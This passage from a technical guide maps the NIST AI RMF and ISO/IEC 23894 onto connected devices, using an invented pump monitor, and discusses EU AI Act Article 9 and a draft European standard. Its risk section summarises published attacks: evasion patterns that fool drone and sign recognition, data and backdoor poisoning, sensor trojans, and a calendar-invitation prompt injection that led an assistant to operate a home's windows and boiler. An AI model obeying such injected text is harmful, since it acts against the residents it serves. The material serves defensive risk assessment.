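| Map | 5.4.1 the organisation and its context; 6.3.2 scope; 6.3.3 context; 6.3.4 risk criteria; 6.4.2.2 assets; 6.4.2.3 risk sources; 6.4.2.4 events and outcomes; 6.4.2.6 consequences; 6.4.3.1–6.4.3.3 risk analysis; 6.7 recording |
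| Measure | 5.7.1–5.7.2 improvement; 6.3.4 risk criteria; 6.4.2.5 controls; 6.4.3.2–6.4.3.3 analysis of consequences and likelihood; 6.4.4 risk evaluation; 6.6 monitoring; 6.7 recording |
| Manage | 5.5 implementation; 5.6 evaluation of the framework; 5.7.1–5.7.2 improvement; 6.5.2–6.5.3 treatment; 6.6 monitoring; 6.7 recording |
| No match, according to NIST | 6.2 communication and consultation |

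The crosswalk matches clauses to whole functions. It maps monitoring under clause 6.6 to Measure and Manage, for example, but those two functions contain 35 subcategories, and NIST does not say which of them apply. A match also does not mean that the two texts have the same content. Several clauses in the table, including 5.5, 5.6 and 5.7, contain nothing about AI and only refer the reader to ISO 31000. The crosswalk helps a maker find related sections, but the maker cannot use it to show that work done for one document satisfies the other.

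ISO/IEC 23894 treats the analysis of consequences and likelihood as one step, while the NIST framework divides it between Map and Measure. Under Map 5.1, an organisation records the likelihood and size of each impact it has identified, often from past experience or reports about similar systems. Under Measure, it tests the system. A team that keeps a single record for both documents should give the early estimate and the measured result separate dated entries, so that people can later tell which one the company relied on.

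The crosswalk also misses some matches. It omits clause 6.3.1, although that clause's AI inventory corresponds closely to Govern 1.6. It matches the identification of controls only to Measure, although Map 4 also covers the controls on each component. It leaves out the eight principles in clause 4, even from its note on clauses without a match.

That note names only clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, and the claim fits poorly with the AI RMF itself. Govern 5 and Map 5.2 cover consultation. Govern 5 is about engagement with people who affect an AI system or are affected by it. Under it, an organisation should have policies for collecting feedback from outside the team and a way of using that feedback in the design. Under Map 5.2, it should have staff and practices to support regular engagement, including feedback on unexpected impacts. For communication, teams should tell others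 about the impacts of their technology under Govern 4.2 and inform affected communities about incidents under Manage 4.3.

NIST matches clause 5.4.5, on establishing communication and consultation, to Govern, but leaves clause 6.2 unmatched. The reason may be that communication runs through the whole process and belongs to no single function, although recording also runs through the process and NIST matches it to three functions. A device team can reasonably correct the table by linking clause 6.2 to Govern 5 and Map 5.2. Otherwise, a maker that starts from the AI RMF might think it needs a second consultation process for ISO/IEC 23894, when one set of interviews with residents and installers could serve both.

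### Why ISO/IEC 23894 does not satisfy Article 9

Some devices will also fall under the European Union's AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, and following ISO/IEC 23894 is not enough to meet that requirement.

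The main reason is that Article 9 concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 concerns effects on the organisation's objectives. If the thermostat maker buys insurance against claims from residents of cold houses, it has shared the risk in ISO terms, and the part it keeps may now meet its risk criteria. But the houses are still as cold as before, so the insurance does not reduce the risks that Article 9 covers.

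Article 9 is also more specific than ISO/IEC 23894. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the effects on children and other vulnerable groups. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand, and reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, and a company can follow it with objectives and criteria that omit any of these requirements. If the company makes residents' safety an objective from the start, much of its ISO work will be useful evidence, but it will still have to check that evidence against each of the Act's requirements.

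A further reason is legal. The Act presumes that a high-risk system meets a requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard for that requirement, meaning a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared by then. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management.

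A buyer could therefore wrongly assume from the name of the European edition, EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024, that it has the legal effect of a harmonised standard. The letters "EN" mean only that the standards bodies of 34 countries have to adopt it as a national standard.

iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* describes a newer ISO/IEC document that comes closer to the concerns of Article 9. ISO/IEC 42005 is a guide to assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and societies, and its final draft, ISO/IEC's *ISO IEC FDIS 42005*, has an annex on using it with ISO/IEC 23894. A device maker could use the two together to keep residents in view throughout the risk process. But ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance as well, and following it creates no presumption of compliance.

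### The European standard for AI risk management

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing a standard, prEN 18228, to support the Act's risk management requirements. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", whereas ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2026) describes ISO 31000 as guidelines for that purpose.

The draft contains requirements as well as guidance. As is traditional in product safety, the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them and checks that the controls work. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and harm as injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of those. A burst pipe that leaves an elderly resident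 without heating would count, but one that only ruins a carpet probably would not.

Like the NIST framework, the European draft does not set an acceptable level of risk, so providers must establish their own objective criteria. But the draft defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", while NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation. The invented company that accepted one misjudged night in 100 could still align with the AI RMF. Under the European draft, it would also have to explain why society should accept that many cold houses when a competitor misjudges only one night in 10,000.

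The standard is late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, gives delayed standards as one cause of a heavier compliance burden than expected. The draft went out for public comment, known as the enquiry, on 7 May 2026. The German enquiry closed on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. iTeh Standards lists a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027.

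Under a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18228 takes that route, its first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. A maker can use the draft now to plan its work, but should expect to revise its records at least once. The presumption of compliance will begin only when the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal.

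### Which devices the Act covers, and from when

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadlines. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and biometrics, apply from 2 December 2027. The article gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I. The later date probably applies to most high-risk connected devices, because Section A includes the laws on medical devices, lifts, toys and radio equipment.

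Under the product route, AI in a device is high-risk only if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed laws, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an independent body to assess the product. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces three clarifications that matter for connected devices. First, AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, is not a safety component. Second, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, whatever its everyday purpose. Third, an independent assessment required only because of radio interference or spectrum use does not count, so a Wi-Fi chip alone will not make a thermostat high-risk.

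The thermostat is still a difficult case. The maker can describe the occupancy model as an energy-saving feature, which suggests that its purpose is optimisation. But if a wrong guess could leave a frail resident dangerously cold, the model's failure endangers health. Reliable firmware that keeps the house warm regardless of the model would strengthen the argument that the model is not a safety component. The maker should record its reasoning whichever classification it chooses, because the classification determines whether Article 9 applies.

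Article 9 may also become narrower for some products. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. For products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft, Article 9 does not apply directly. (The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, can cover the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, but it has no such effect on Article 9.)

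### Revisions under way

ISO is revising ISO 31000 but still lists the 2018 edition as the published one. Comments on a committee draft, an early version that national standards bodies review, closed on 1 March 2026. Committee drafts often change, so a device maker has no reason to rebuild its process around this one.

ISO/IEC 23894 cites ISO 31000 by year, and under its own rule on dated references only the 2018 edition applies, even after the new edition of ISO 31000 appears. Clause numbers may differ between the two editions. The most recent version of ISO/IEC 23894 on sale is the 2023 text, in its 2024 British edition, and ISO's usual five-year review would fall in 2028. Until then, a maker should keep a copy of the 2018 guidelines and put the edition year beside every clause number in its records.

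## Starting the mapping: the boundary, the people responsible and the record

A crosswalk compares two documents, so it cannot show whether a device is safe. For that, a team needs a mapping, a record that links each outcome or clause to a test, a responsible person or a feature of one particular device. Before filling in the first row, the team has to list the device's parts, decide which ones the mapping covers and find out who controls each one. It also has to state the device's purpose and set its risk criteria.

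### The pump monitor

A thermostat has few parts and one main danger, so the example from here on is an industrial device. The device and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

A manufacturer has sold 10,000 pump monitors to water utilities. Each monitor sits on an electric pump and has a vibration sensor that records a short sample, or window, once a minute. A small model on the device classifies each window as coming from a healthy pump or one with a developing fault, such as a worn bearing. After three fault classifications in a row, the firmware opens a relay and stops the pump.

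Each pump vibrates slightly differently, so each monitor learns what is normal for its own pump and keeps adjusting, which is a form of continuous learning. The manufacturer also sends new firmware and new models to the whole fleet over the air.

If the monitor misses a fault, the pump may wreck itself. The monitor could also stop a healthy pump, and a district may then lose water pressure unless a standby pump takes over. As with the thermostat, switching the pump off is therefore not automatically safe.

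The monitor counts as operational technology, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) defines to include devices that detect physical changes as well as those that cause them. The September draft of that guide adds water systems and the industrial Internet of Things to its introduction. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists water among the sectors that the planned AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure will cover. The manufacturer should expect questions based on both the guide and the profile.

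### Listing the parts and drawing the boundary

The parts list should include parts that other companies make or run. The team then draws the system boundary, the line between what the mapping covers and what the team treats as surroundings.

| Part | Who controls it | Inside the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor | The chip maker designs it and the installer mounts it | Yes |
| Processor and firmware | The chip maker and the manufacturer | Yes |
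| Model as delivered | The model supplier trains it and the manufacturer approves it | Yes |
| Adjustments to each pump | The manufacturer sets their limits | Yes |
| Stop relay | The manufacturer supplies it and the installer wires it | Yes |
| Update channel | The manufacturer | Yes |
| Site network | The utility | No (dependency) |
| Pump, standby pump and overload switch | The utility | No (dependency) |

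A workable rule is to include every part that the manufacturer supplies or can change and that can affect the decision to stop the pump. The manufacturer cannot test every utility's network, so it records the network as a dependency and lists its assumptions about that network. "The site has a standby pump that starts within a minute" is an assumption that somebody can check. Radanliev and colleagues add that a team should trace dependencies on algorithms as well as physical connections and data flows, because a weakness in one component can spread to others. In the pump monitor, the adjustments learned for each pump depend on the delivered model, so a new model could make weeks of local learning useless.

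If the boundary includes only the model, the team can miss failures that start in the sensor or its installation. Suppose the team tests the model on recordings from healthy and faulty pumps. It might classify every one correctly. But if an installer leaves a mounting bolt loose, much of the vibration never reaches the sensor, and the model receives a weak, smooth signal and reports a healthy pump while the bearing fails. The test wouldn't reveal this problem because all the recordings came from properly mounted sensors.

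The update channel causes a different problem, because the test result applies to one version of the model and an update can replace that version on 10,000 pumps overnight. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's article about electricity companies, warns that a vendor can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the configuration baseline that a utility monitors under its reliability rules. The update may then never go through the utility's change process. The article presents an argument, not a survey of incidents, but a water utility that tracks only firmware versions could miss model updates in the same way.

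An error in the boundary also carries over into later work. Under NIST's Measure 2.4, 2.6 and 2.7, the organisation monitors components and evaluates safety and security "as identified in the MAP function". If the team leaves the sensor out under Map, it can complete all three entries without testing the sensor. ISO/IEC's advice to consider the whole system supports using the wider boundary, but a team still has to list the system's parts to know what it includes.

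Separate reviews can leave similar gaps even when each reviewer does a good job. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, describes a hypothetical robot that passes two such reviews. The security testers look for familiar software flaws, and the safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether an attacker could alter the sensor's input and make the robot move dangerously. The pump monitor could pass the same two reviews with the same gap.

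### What the AI RMF leaves out about sensors

In *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors*, Stewart, Moss and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case for putting the sensor inside the boundary. They applied the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI to five types of sensor and described the main concerns for each of the 35 combinations. They also colour-coded each combination by relative risk, based on their own judgement rather than measurements.

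| Type of sensor | Where the data goes |
|---|---|
| Traditional | Stays on the device until somebody transfers it |
| Internet of Things | Travels over the network to central storage |
| AIoT | Travels to a model in the cloud |
| Edge AI | Goes to a model on the device or a nearby processor |
| TinyML | Stays on the device, which runs a very small model |

More advanced sensors can raise some risks and lower others. Privacy and security risks grow when a sensor joins a network, and some of them shrink again when the model moves onto the device, because the raw data no longer has to leave. But validity can get worse, because a model small enough for the device can represent less. Compressing a model also tends to increase any bias it already has. Makers often cannot maintain the calibration of edge AI and TinyML sensors remotely. Stewart and colleagues illustrate why calibration matters with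 a blood-oxygen sensor, which has to suit the patient's skin tone to work properly.

The pump monitor shares features with more than one of the five types. It runs its model like a TinyML sensor, but Stewart and colleagues consider the TinyML type harder to attack largely because such sensors have little or no network connection. The monitor's update channel removes that advantage. Its manufacturer should therefore take the validity concerns from the TinyML column and the security concerns from the columns for networked sensors.

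Stewart and colleagues also list five groups of risks that they think the AI RMF does not capture:

- a flood of proprietary data, much of it poor
- surveillance too widespread for people to give meaningful consent
- designers' growing power over how people behave
- electronic waste and the environmental cost of manufacturing
- changes in users' attitudes and habits, including loss of skill

The point about poor data matters most for the pump monitor. Cheap sensors are more likely to produce incomplete or inaccurate readings, and data quality varies with manufacturing differences, sensor drift and battery age. A careful team could cover all this under the AI RMF's "valid and reliable" characteristic, but it is easy to overlook because none of the framework's 72 subcategories mentions sensors.

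Waste is a gap because Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and managing AI models, but not of making and eventually scrapping 10,000 circuit boards. Loss of skill is harder to judge. A technician who used to notice a failing bearing by its sound may stop listening once the monitor does the job, and then be unable to take over when the monitor fails.

Stewart and colleagues drew up the list at a workshop and call it provisional. Some of it is speculative because it concerns a future with far more sensors than today. They also examined only the AI RMF, not ISO/IEC 23894, whose Annex B does cover hardware.

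### Naming the people responsible

The parts list shows five organisations with some control over a single pump monitor: the chip maker, the model supplier, the manufacturer, the installer and the utility. Stewart and colleagues warn that nobody can assign responsibility for sensors by category, because the owner may be anyone from a householder to a city government. The manufacturer therefore has to work out responsibility part by part, and for each part it should ask separately who can change it and who has to produce evidence that it works.

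The answers often differ. Only the chip maker can change the sensor's design, but the manufacturer chose that sensor and should be able to show that it suits pumps. If the chip maker will not share its test data, the manufacturer can test a sample itself. The installer does the mounting, but the manufacturer writes the instructions and can design a check that detects a loose bolt.

Responsibility for drift is especially easy to leave unassigned when two companies are involved. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists model drift and bypassed safety processes among the risks that owners and operators must manage. The utility owns the pumps but cannot inspect or retrain the model. The manufacturer can do both but does not know when the utility replaces a motor or changes a pump's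 speed. Their contract should require the utility to report such changes and the manufacturer to say whether the monitor still works after them.

A list of companies with control also leaves out people who are affected by the system but have no control over it. A NIST crosswalk uses a scheme from ISO/IEC 5339, a guide to AI applications, that considers stakeholders from the perspectives of making, using and being affected by a system. The households served by the pump are affected by the system. They have no contract with the manufacturer and may never have heard of the monitor, so someone at the utility or the manufacturer has to represent them when the team sets its risk criteria.

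### Intended use, tested conditions and risk criteria

Under Map 1.1 and Map 3.3, an organisation documents the system's purpose, setting and scope. For the pump monitor, a usable statement might be: "Detects bearing wear and imbalance in electric water pumps of 5 to 75 kilowatts, and stops the pump, at sites with an automatic standby pump." The statement should also exclude some uses. The monitor must not be able to stop a fire pump, which should keep running even if it destroys itself. The monitor also should not be used on a pump with a known fault, because it would learn the faulty vibration as normal.

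The tested conditions are usually narrower than the intended use. For example, the manufacturer may have tested pumps only up to 50 kilowatts, at fixed speeds and between 0°C and 40°C. If the intended use includes larger pumps, the manufacturer has to test them, turn off their stop function or narrow the intended use. Writing the intended use and the tested conditions side by side makes the mismatch obvious before a customer discovers it.

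The team sets its risk criteria last, before it runs any tests. A percentage for accuracy would be a poor choice because the monitor makes so many judgements. At one window a minute, it judges 1,440 windows a day for each pump and 14.4 million a day across the fleet. A model that misjudges only one healthy window in 10,000 would still raise a false alarm on each pump about once a week.

The rule of three bad windows in a row should help, but the errors are not independent. Air in the pipe or heavy work next door can disturb the pump for ten minutes and spoil every window in that time. The team therefore has to measure the rate of false stops on real pumps. Calculating it from the model's accuracy would assume independent errors and give a one-in-a-trillion chance of three together, or about one false stop in the entire fleet every 190 years. The rule also delays every stop by a few minutes,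 so the team must confirm that the faults it wants to catch develop more slowly than that.

A better criterion is the number of false stops per pump. Suppose the manufacturer and the utilities agree on no more than one every ten years. A utility with 20 monitors should then expect at most two false stops a year, which it can probably accept. The manufacturer, with 10,000 monitors, could see 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day, and needs enough support staff to handle them. It also needs a limit on the number of pumps that may stop on the same day, because the average would not reveal a faulty update that stops hundreds at once. Finally, the team needs a criterion for missed faults. Otherwise, it could meet its target for false stops with a monitor that never stops a pump.

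### Four forms of record

Organisations record this kind of work in several forms, which answer different questions.

A **profile**, such as the one NIST is planning for critical infrastructure, sets out what a sector or type of user wants. It covers many products, so it cannot contain the evidence for any single product.

A **control crosswalk** links outcomes to controls that a company may already have. The better ones also give the type of each link. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), for example, connects AI RMF entries to a general catalogue of security and governance controls. It marks each pair as "equal", "subset of" (the entry falls within a broader control) or "intersects with" (the two overlap), and scores the strength of the link. Map 1.5, on risk tolerance, is marked as equal to the catalogue's risk tolerance control, with a score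 of 10. Govern 1.6, on the inventory of AI systems, only intersects with the control for general asset inventories and scores 5.

The types help a company avoid assuming that its list of laptops and servers satisfies Govern 1.6. The scores need more caution, because Govern 1.6 also gets only a 5 for its link to a control that calls for an inventory of AI systems, which is a much closer match than the general asset inventory. Even an "equal" link only compares two sentences and doesn't show whether the pump monitor meets either of them.

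A **risk register** lists risks with their likelihood, consequences, responses and owners. Its main advantage is that senior managers can use it. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 7 December, explains how registers for individual technologies can feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's bulletin on the draft recommends expressing the risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other kinds of risk. A false stop might then appear as an expected annual cost. That helps with budgeting, but the test behind the figure can be left out when the figure is reported to senior managers, so each entry should cite the test.

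An **assurance case** is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Kapusta and colleagues start with the claim that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The pump monitor's team could divide this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each: that the sensor measures the pump's real vibration, that the model recognises faults from that vibration, that the relay works, and that updates do not undermine any of these. Kapusta and colleagues expect teams to reuse existing safety and security documents, and add an assurance plan for keeping the case valid after deployment.

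An assurance case is the best of the four forms for finding gaps between parts, because a missing sensor test leaves a claim without supporting evidence. It also takes the most work, and a well-written argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. A small manufacturer could start with a table of detailed rows, then use those rows as evidence for an assurance case if a customer wants one.

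### Published mappings

Published mappings differ in how directly they apply to devices. Many connect one document to another, such as the crosswalk to Singapore's AI Verify listed on NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page. The security certification body HITRUST has published a typed crosswalk for ISO/IEC 23894, but says the standard overlaps only slightly with its own requirements because it does not focus on security. In medicine, Kapusta and colleagues point to BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying the medical-device risk standard ISO 14971 to machine learning.

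| Source | What it links | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Controls Framework | AI RMF entries | General security and governance controls |
| HITRUST | ISO/IEC 23894 guidance | A small number of security requirements |
| BS/AAMI 34971 | The risk process for medical devices | Machine learning |
| NIST's concept note | Infrastructure systems, including plant monitors and autonomous vehicles | Features that make them more trustworthy |
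| Stewart and colleagues | The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | Five types of sensor, with wearables and home appliances among the examples |

Stewart and colleagues come closest to mapping a device because they start from physical components. But they describe types of sensor rather than a particular product, so they don't give test results, thresholds or the people responsible. The pump monitor's manufacturer can use their list of concerns but has to supply those details itself.

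### Three complete rows

The rows below cover the model's decisions, the sensor and the update channel. NIST's official crosswalk pairs all three ISO clauses, among others, with the Measure function. Choosing among the paired clauses is a matter of judgement.

| AI RMF outcome | ISO/IEC 23894 clause | Design feature | Test | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.5: the system is valid and reliable | 6.4.3.3, likelihood | The firmware stops the pump only after three bad windows in a row | Run monitors on 30 healthy pumps at several utilities for a year | No false stops | Head of data science |
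| Measure 2.6: the system can fail safely | 6.4.4, risk evaluation | If the sensor signal fails a check, the model loses its power to stop the pump and the control room gets an alert | On 20 units, cut the cable, loosen the mounting and freeze the signal (60 trials) | An alert within five minutes in every trial, and no pump stops | Hardware safety engineer |
| Measure 2.7: the team has evaluated security and resilience | 6.4.2.5, controls | The monitor installs only updates with the manufacturer's digital signature | Send unsigned and altered updates to every hardware version | The monitor rejects all of them and keeps working | Head of product security |

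The threshold in the first row follows from the risk criterion. If the true rate were one false stop per pump every ten years, 30 pumps would produce about three false stops a year, and the chance of seeing none in a year would be about 5%. A year without a false stop is therefore good evidence that the rate is lower, provided the 30 pumps resemble the other 9,970.

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a monitor that failed to respond to one sensor fault in 20 would still have almost a 5% chance of passing all 60 trials. The team should record that limit and run more trials if the utilities want greater certainty.

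In practice, each row also needs the date, the name of the person in the role, the hardware, firmware and model versions, and the edition of each guidance document.

### Telling evidence from paperwork

A different manufacturer might fill in the second row like this:

| AI RMF outcome | ISO/IEC 23894 clause | Design feature | Test | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.6: the system can fail safely | 6.4.4, risk evaluation | Covered by the AI Safety Policy | Annual policy review | Policy approved | Engineering department |

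The row would look the same if the monitor stopped the pump each time its sensor cable broke, even though every cell is filled and every statement may be true. A policy can be useful evidence for some entries under Govern, where the outcome is itself a policy, but Measure 2.6 concerns what the device does.

A reviewer can usually tell the two kinds of row apart with a few questions:

- **What result would have made this row fail?** For the detailed row, a single late alert would be enough. The policy row fails only if nobody approves the policy.
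- **Could somebody outside the team repeat the test?** They would need the procedure, the number of units and the exact versions.
- **Who chose the threshold, and when?** A number that first appears after the test may simply describe the result.
- **Does the test include the physical part that could fail?** A simulated sensor fault does not show whether a loose mounting triggers the alert.
- **What can the owner do about a bad result?** The owner should be a person with the authority to delay a shipment or withdraw a model. A department cannot answer the phone at night.
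- **Which changes would make the result out of date?** For the first row, they include a new model, a different sensor and a pump outside the tested conditions.

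## Finding and ranking the risks of a networked, learning device

To complete its mapping, a team has to find and rank the device's risks. The table below follows the order in ISO/IEC 23894, from assets to likelihood, and pairs each step with the Map entry that seems closest. The examples come from the invented pump monitor.

| Step in ISO/IEC 23894 | Closest Map entry | Example for the pump monitor |
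|---|---|---|
| Assets | Map 1.1, purpose and setting | The pumps, the water supply and the update signing key |
| Risk sources | Map 2.2, knowledge limits; Map 4.1, component risks | A sensor that loses sensitivity with age |
| Events | Map 3.2, the costs of errors | The monitor reports a failing bearing as healthy |
| Existing controls | Map 4.2, controls on components | A technician inspects the pump twice a year |
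| Consequences | Map 5.1, size of each impact | The pump wrecks itself and a district loses pressure |
| Likelihood | Map 5.1, likelihood of each impact | The number of such failures expected in a year |

A list of only the manufacturer's own property would omit the assets that matter most, which are the utilities' pumps and the water that households depend on. The team could also easily undervalue the signing key, the secret number that the manufacturer uses to sign its updates. The key costs almost nothing to make, but every monitor will install anything signed with it, so the team should value it as highly as the whole fleet.

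### Names for the risk sources

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives teams and their suppliers a common vocabulary. The names and identifiers below come from the March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The November 2026 draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier NIST series that includes this edition. NIST may renumber the identifiers, so a team should record the edition beside each one.

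| Risk source | Name and identifier in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Worn or badly fitted sensor | None |
| Deceived sensor | No entry of its own |
| Input made to mislead the model | Evasion (NISTAML.022) |
| Corrupted training or local data | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013); backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) |
| Model copied from the hardware | Model extraction (NISTAML.031) |
| Compromised supplier | Supply chain attacks (NISTAML.05) |
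| Drift | None |
| Instructions hidden in content | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) |

Two of the gaps are deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks and exclude flaws that cause trouble without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. A team that uses only their taxonomy as its checklist will therefore miss wear and drift, which probably cause more failures in an ordinary year than attacks do.

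### Worn sensors, deceived sensors and compromised suppliers

A worn sensor often still produces plausible readings. If the adhesive under the pump monitor's sensor ages, less vibration reaches the sensor, and the model receives a signal like that of a smoother-running pump. A damaged cable may instead add noise that resembles a fault. The manufacturer can estimate how often each problem occurs by examining returned units.

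An attacker can also falsify a sensor's readings with sound, light or radio waves. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such attacks, reports that acoustic and electromagnetic attacks typically have a short range and need bulky, expensive equipment, although a smartphone can sometimes supply the sound. These limits make such attacks unlikely against a pump in a locked building, but a doorbell camera on a public street is easier to reach.

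A compromised supplier can make a device's sensors much easier to attack. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SenTrojan*, modified the analogue circuits of 14 commercial sensors of six kinds so that a chosen light, sound or radio signal would make each one give false readings or stop working. The attack succeeded in 82% to 100% of the 50 trials on each sensor. Without the signal, the readings were more than 97% similar to those of unmodified sensors, so a factory inspection that tolerates a 5% error would probably have passed all 14.

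Two of the sensors were accelerometers, the type of part a pump monitor might use to measure vibration. Sound shifted the angle one of them reported by as much as 159°, while an unmodified unit was unaffected.

These tests used real sensors but simulated the accidents. For example, when Wang and colleagues forced a brake-pressure sensor to read zero, a simulated car crashed. They built the circuits themselves, so the work shows that such tampering is possible and hard to notice, but not that any supplier has done it. An attacker would still have to bring the trigger close to each pump, so a bad batch of sensors could put the same weakness in all 10,000 monitors, but no one could exploit it in all of them at once.

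A tampered model is more dangerous than tampered hardware in that one update delivers it to the whole fleet. Vassilev and colleagues list only tampered models under supply chain attacks on predictive models, so the team has to add tampered hardware to its own list.

### Inputs made to mislead the model

In an evasion attack, the sensor measures correctly but the model's output is wrong. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated one on camera drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in each image and tries to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as if the person had moved away.

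The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking model draw too small a box. The drone approaches, the pattern shrinks the box again, and the drone keeps coming until it crashes or somebody can catch it with a net.

The attack succeeded in every physical trial against a drone that the researchers had built using a tracking model they knew in full. They also tested it on three commercial drones (the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI NEO and HoverAir X1) without inside knowledge of the models, and showed that it could lead to capture or a crash. The 100% success rate applies only to the drone the researchers built, so a risk assessment for a commercial product should not use that figure.

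Cars have a similar weakness. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove two production vehicles past altered signs, ten times in each scenario. The vehicles' screens displayed the sign the attacker wanted in 97% of all runs. This is strong evidence about sign recognition but weaker evidence about accidents, because the researchers measured success by the sign on the screen, not by a change in the car's speed.

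For the pump monitor, an attacker might bolt on a device that shakes the pipework the way a worn bearing would. Anyone with that much access could switch off the pump instead, so the team can rank this risk low. Evasion should rank higher for devices that monitor public spaces, where an attacker only has to walk into view.

### Corrupted data, copied models and drift

Poisoning changes what a model learns by corrupting its training data. Suppose the supplier of the pump monitor's model buys recordings from outside contractors. If enough recordings of one kind of fault are labeled "healthy", the model will miss that fault on every pump. In backdoor poisoning, the model learns to fail only when a chosen pattern appears, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the problem.

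The monitor also learns on site, so a person who disturbed a pump during its first weeks could distort the baseline the monitor learns as normal. The distorted baseline would affect only that pump's monitoring unless the manufacturer collected local data to retrain the shared model.

Copying a pump's model helps an attacker prepare, though it does not damage the pump. An attacker can buy one monitor, read the model out of its memory and try misleading inputs in private until one works. For their strongest attack, Xie and colleagues assume the attacker has bought the same drone and reverse-engineered it. Their tests on commercial drones suggest that keeping a model secret offers only limited protection, because a pattern developed on other models could still mislead the drones.

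Drift can occur without an attacker. For example, if a pump's speed changes, the model may mistake the new vibration for a fault or miss a real fault.

The model may give no warning when an input is unlike its training data. Engineers often trust a classification more when the input lies far from the decision boundary, which separates "healthy" from "faulty". Steimers and Schneider (2022) point out in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* that this distance is meaningless where the model had little or no training data. A pump running at an untested speed may produce such inputs, and the model can then misclassify them while appearing confident.

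### Instructions hidden in a calendar invitation

Home assistants built on language models are exposed to indirect prompt injection, a risk source that the pump monitor lacks. The assistant receives its owner's commands as text and also reads emails and calendar entries as text, so it can treat a stranger's words as a command. NIST has added a separate index of attacks on agentic systems to the November draft, and that index is the place for makers of such assistants to start.

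In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated the physical effects in an apartment, using their own accounts. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, it read the title, and the instructions later led it to open the windows, turn on the boiler and operate the lights. An attacker would have needed only the victim's email address.

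The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios, including stealing emails and covertly streaming video. Their written list rates ten of the 14 (71%) as high risk or worse, slightly below the 73% in their summary. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google has since added defences, so the ratings describe the assistant before those changes.

According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an attacker could cause physical harm through any action that the compromised application has permission to perform. A device team should therefore rate the risk of everything the permission allows, not just the attack that was demonstrated. Nassi and colleagues gave the boiler attack a "moderate" safety rating, which seems fair for a boiler that comes on in an empty apartment. But if the same permission lets an attacker turn off the heating in January, the rating should be much higher for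 a home with a frail resident.

### A fault that the monitor learns as normal

A device that keeps learning can also teach itself to ignore a fault. Suppose the pump monitor's local learning works like a moving average. Each day, the monitor compares the pump's vibration, x, with a baseline, b. It reports a fault if x is more than 1 millimetre per second (mm/s) above b. It then moves the baseline 5% of the way towards the latest reading:

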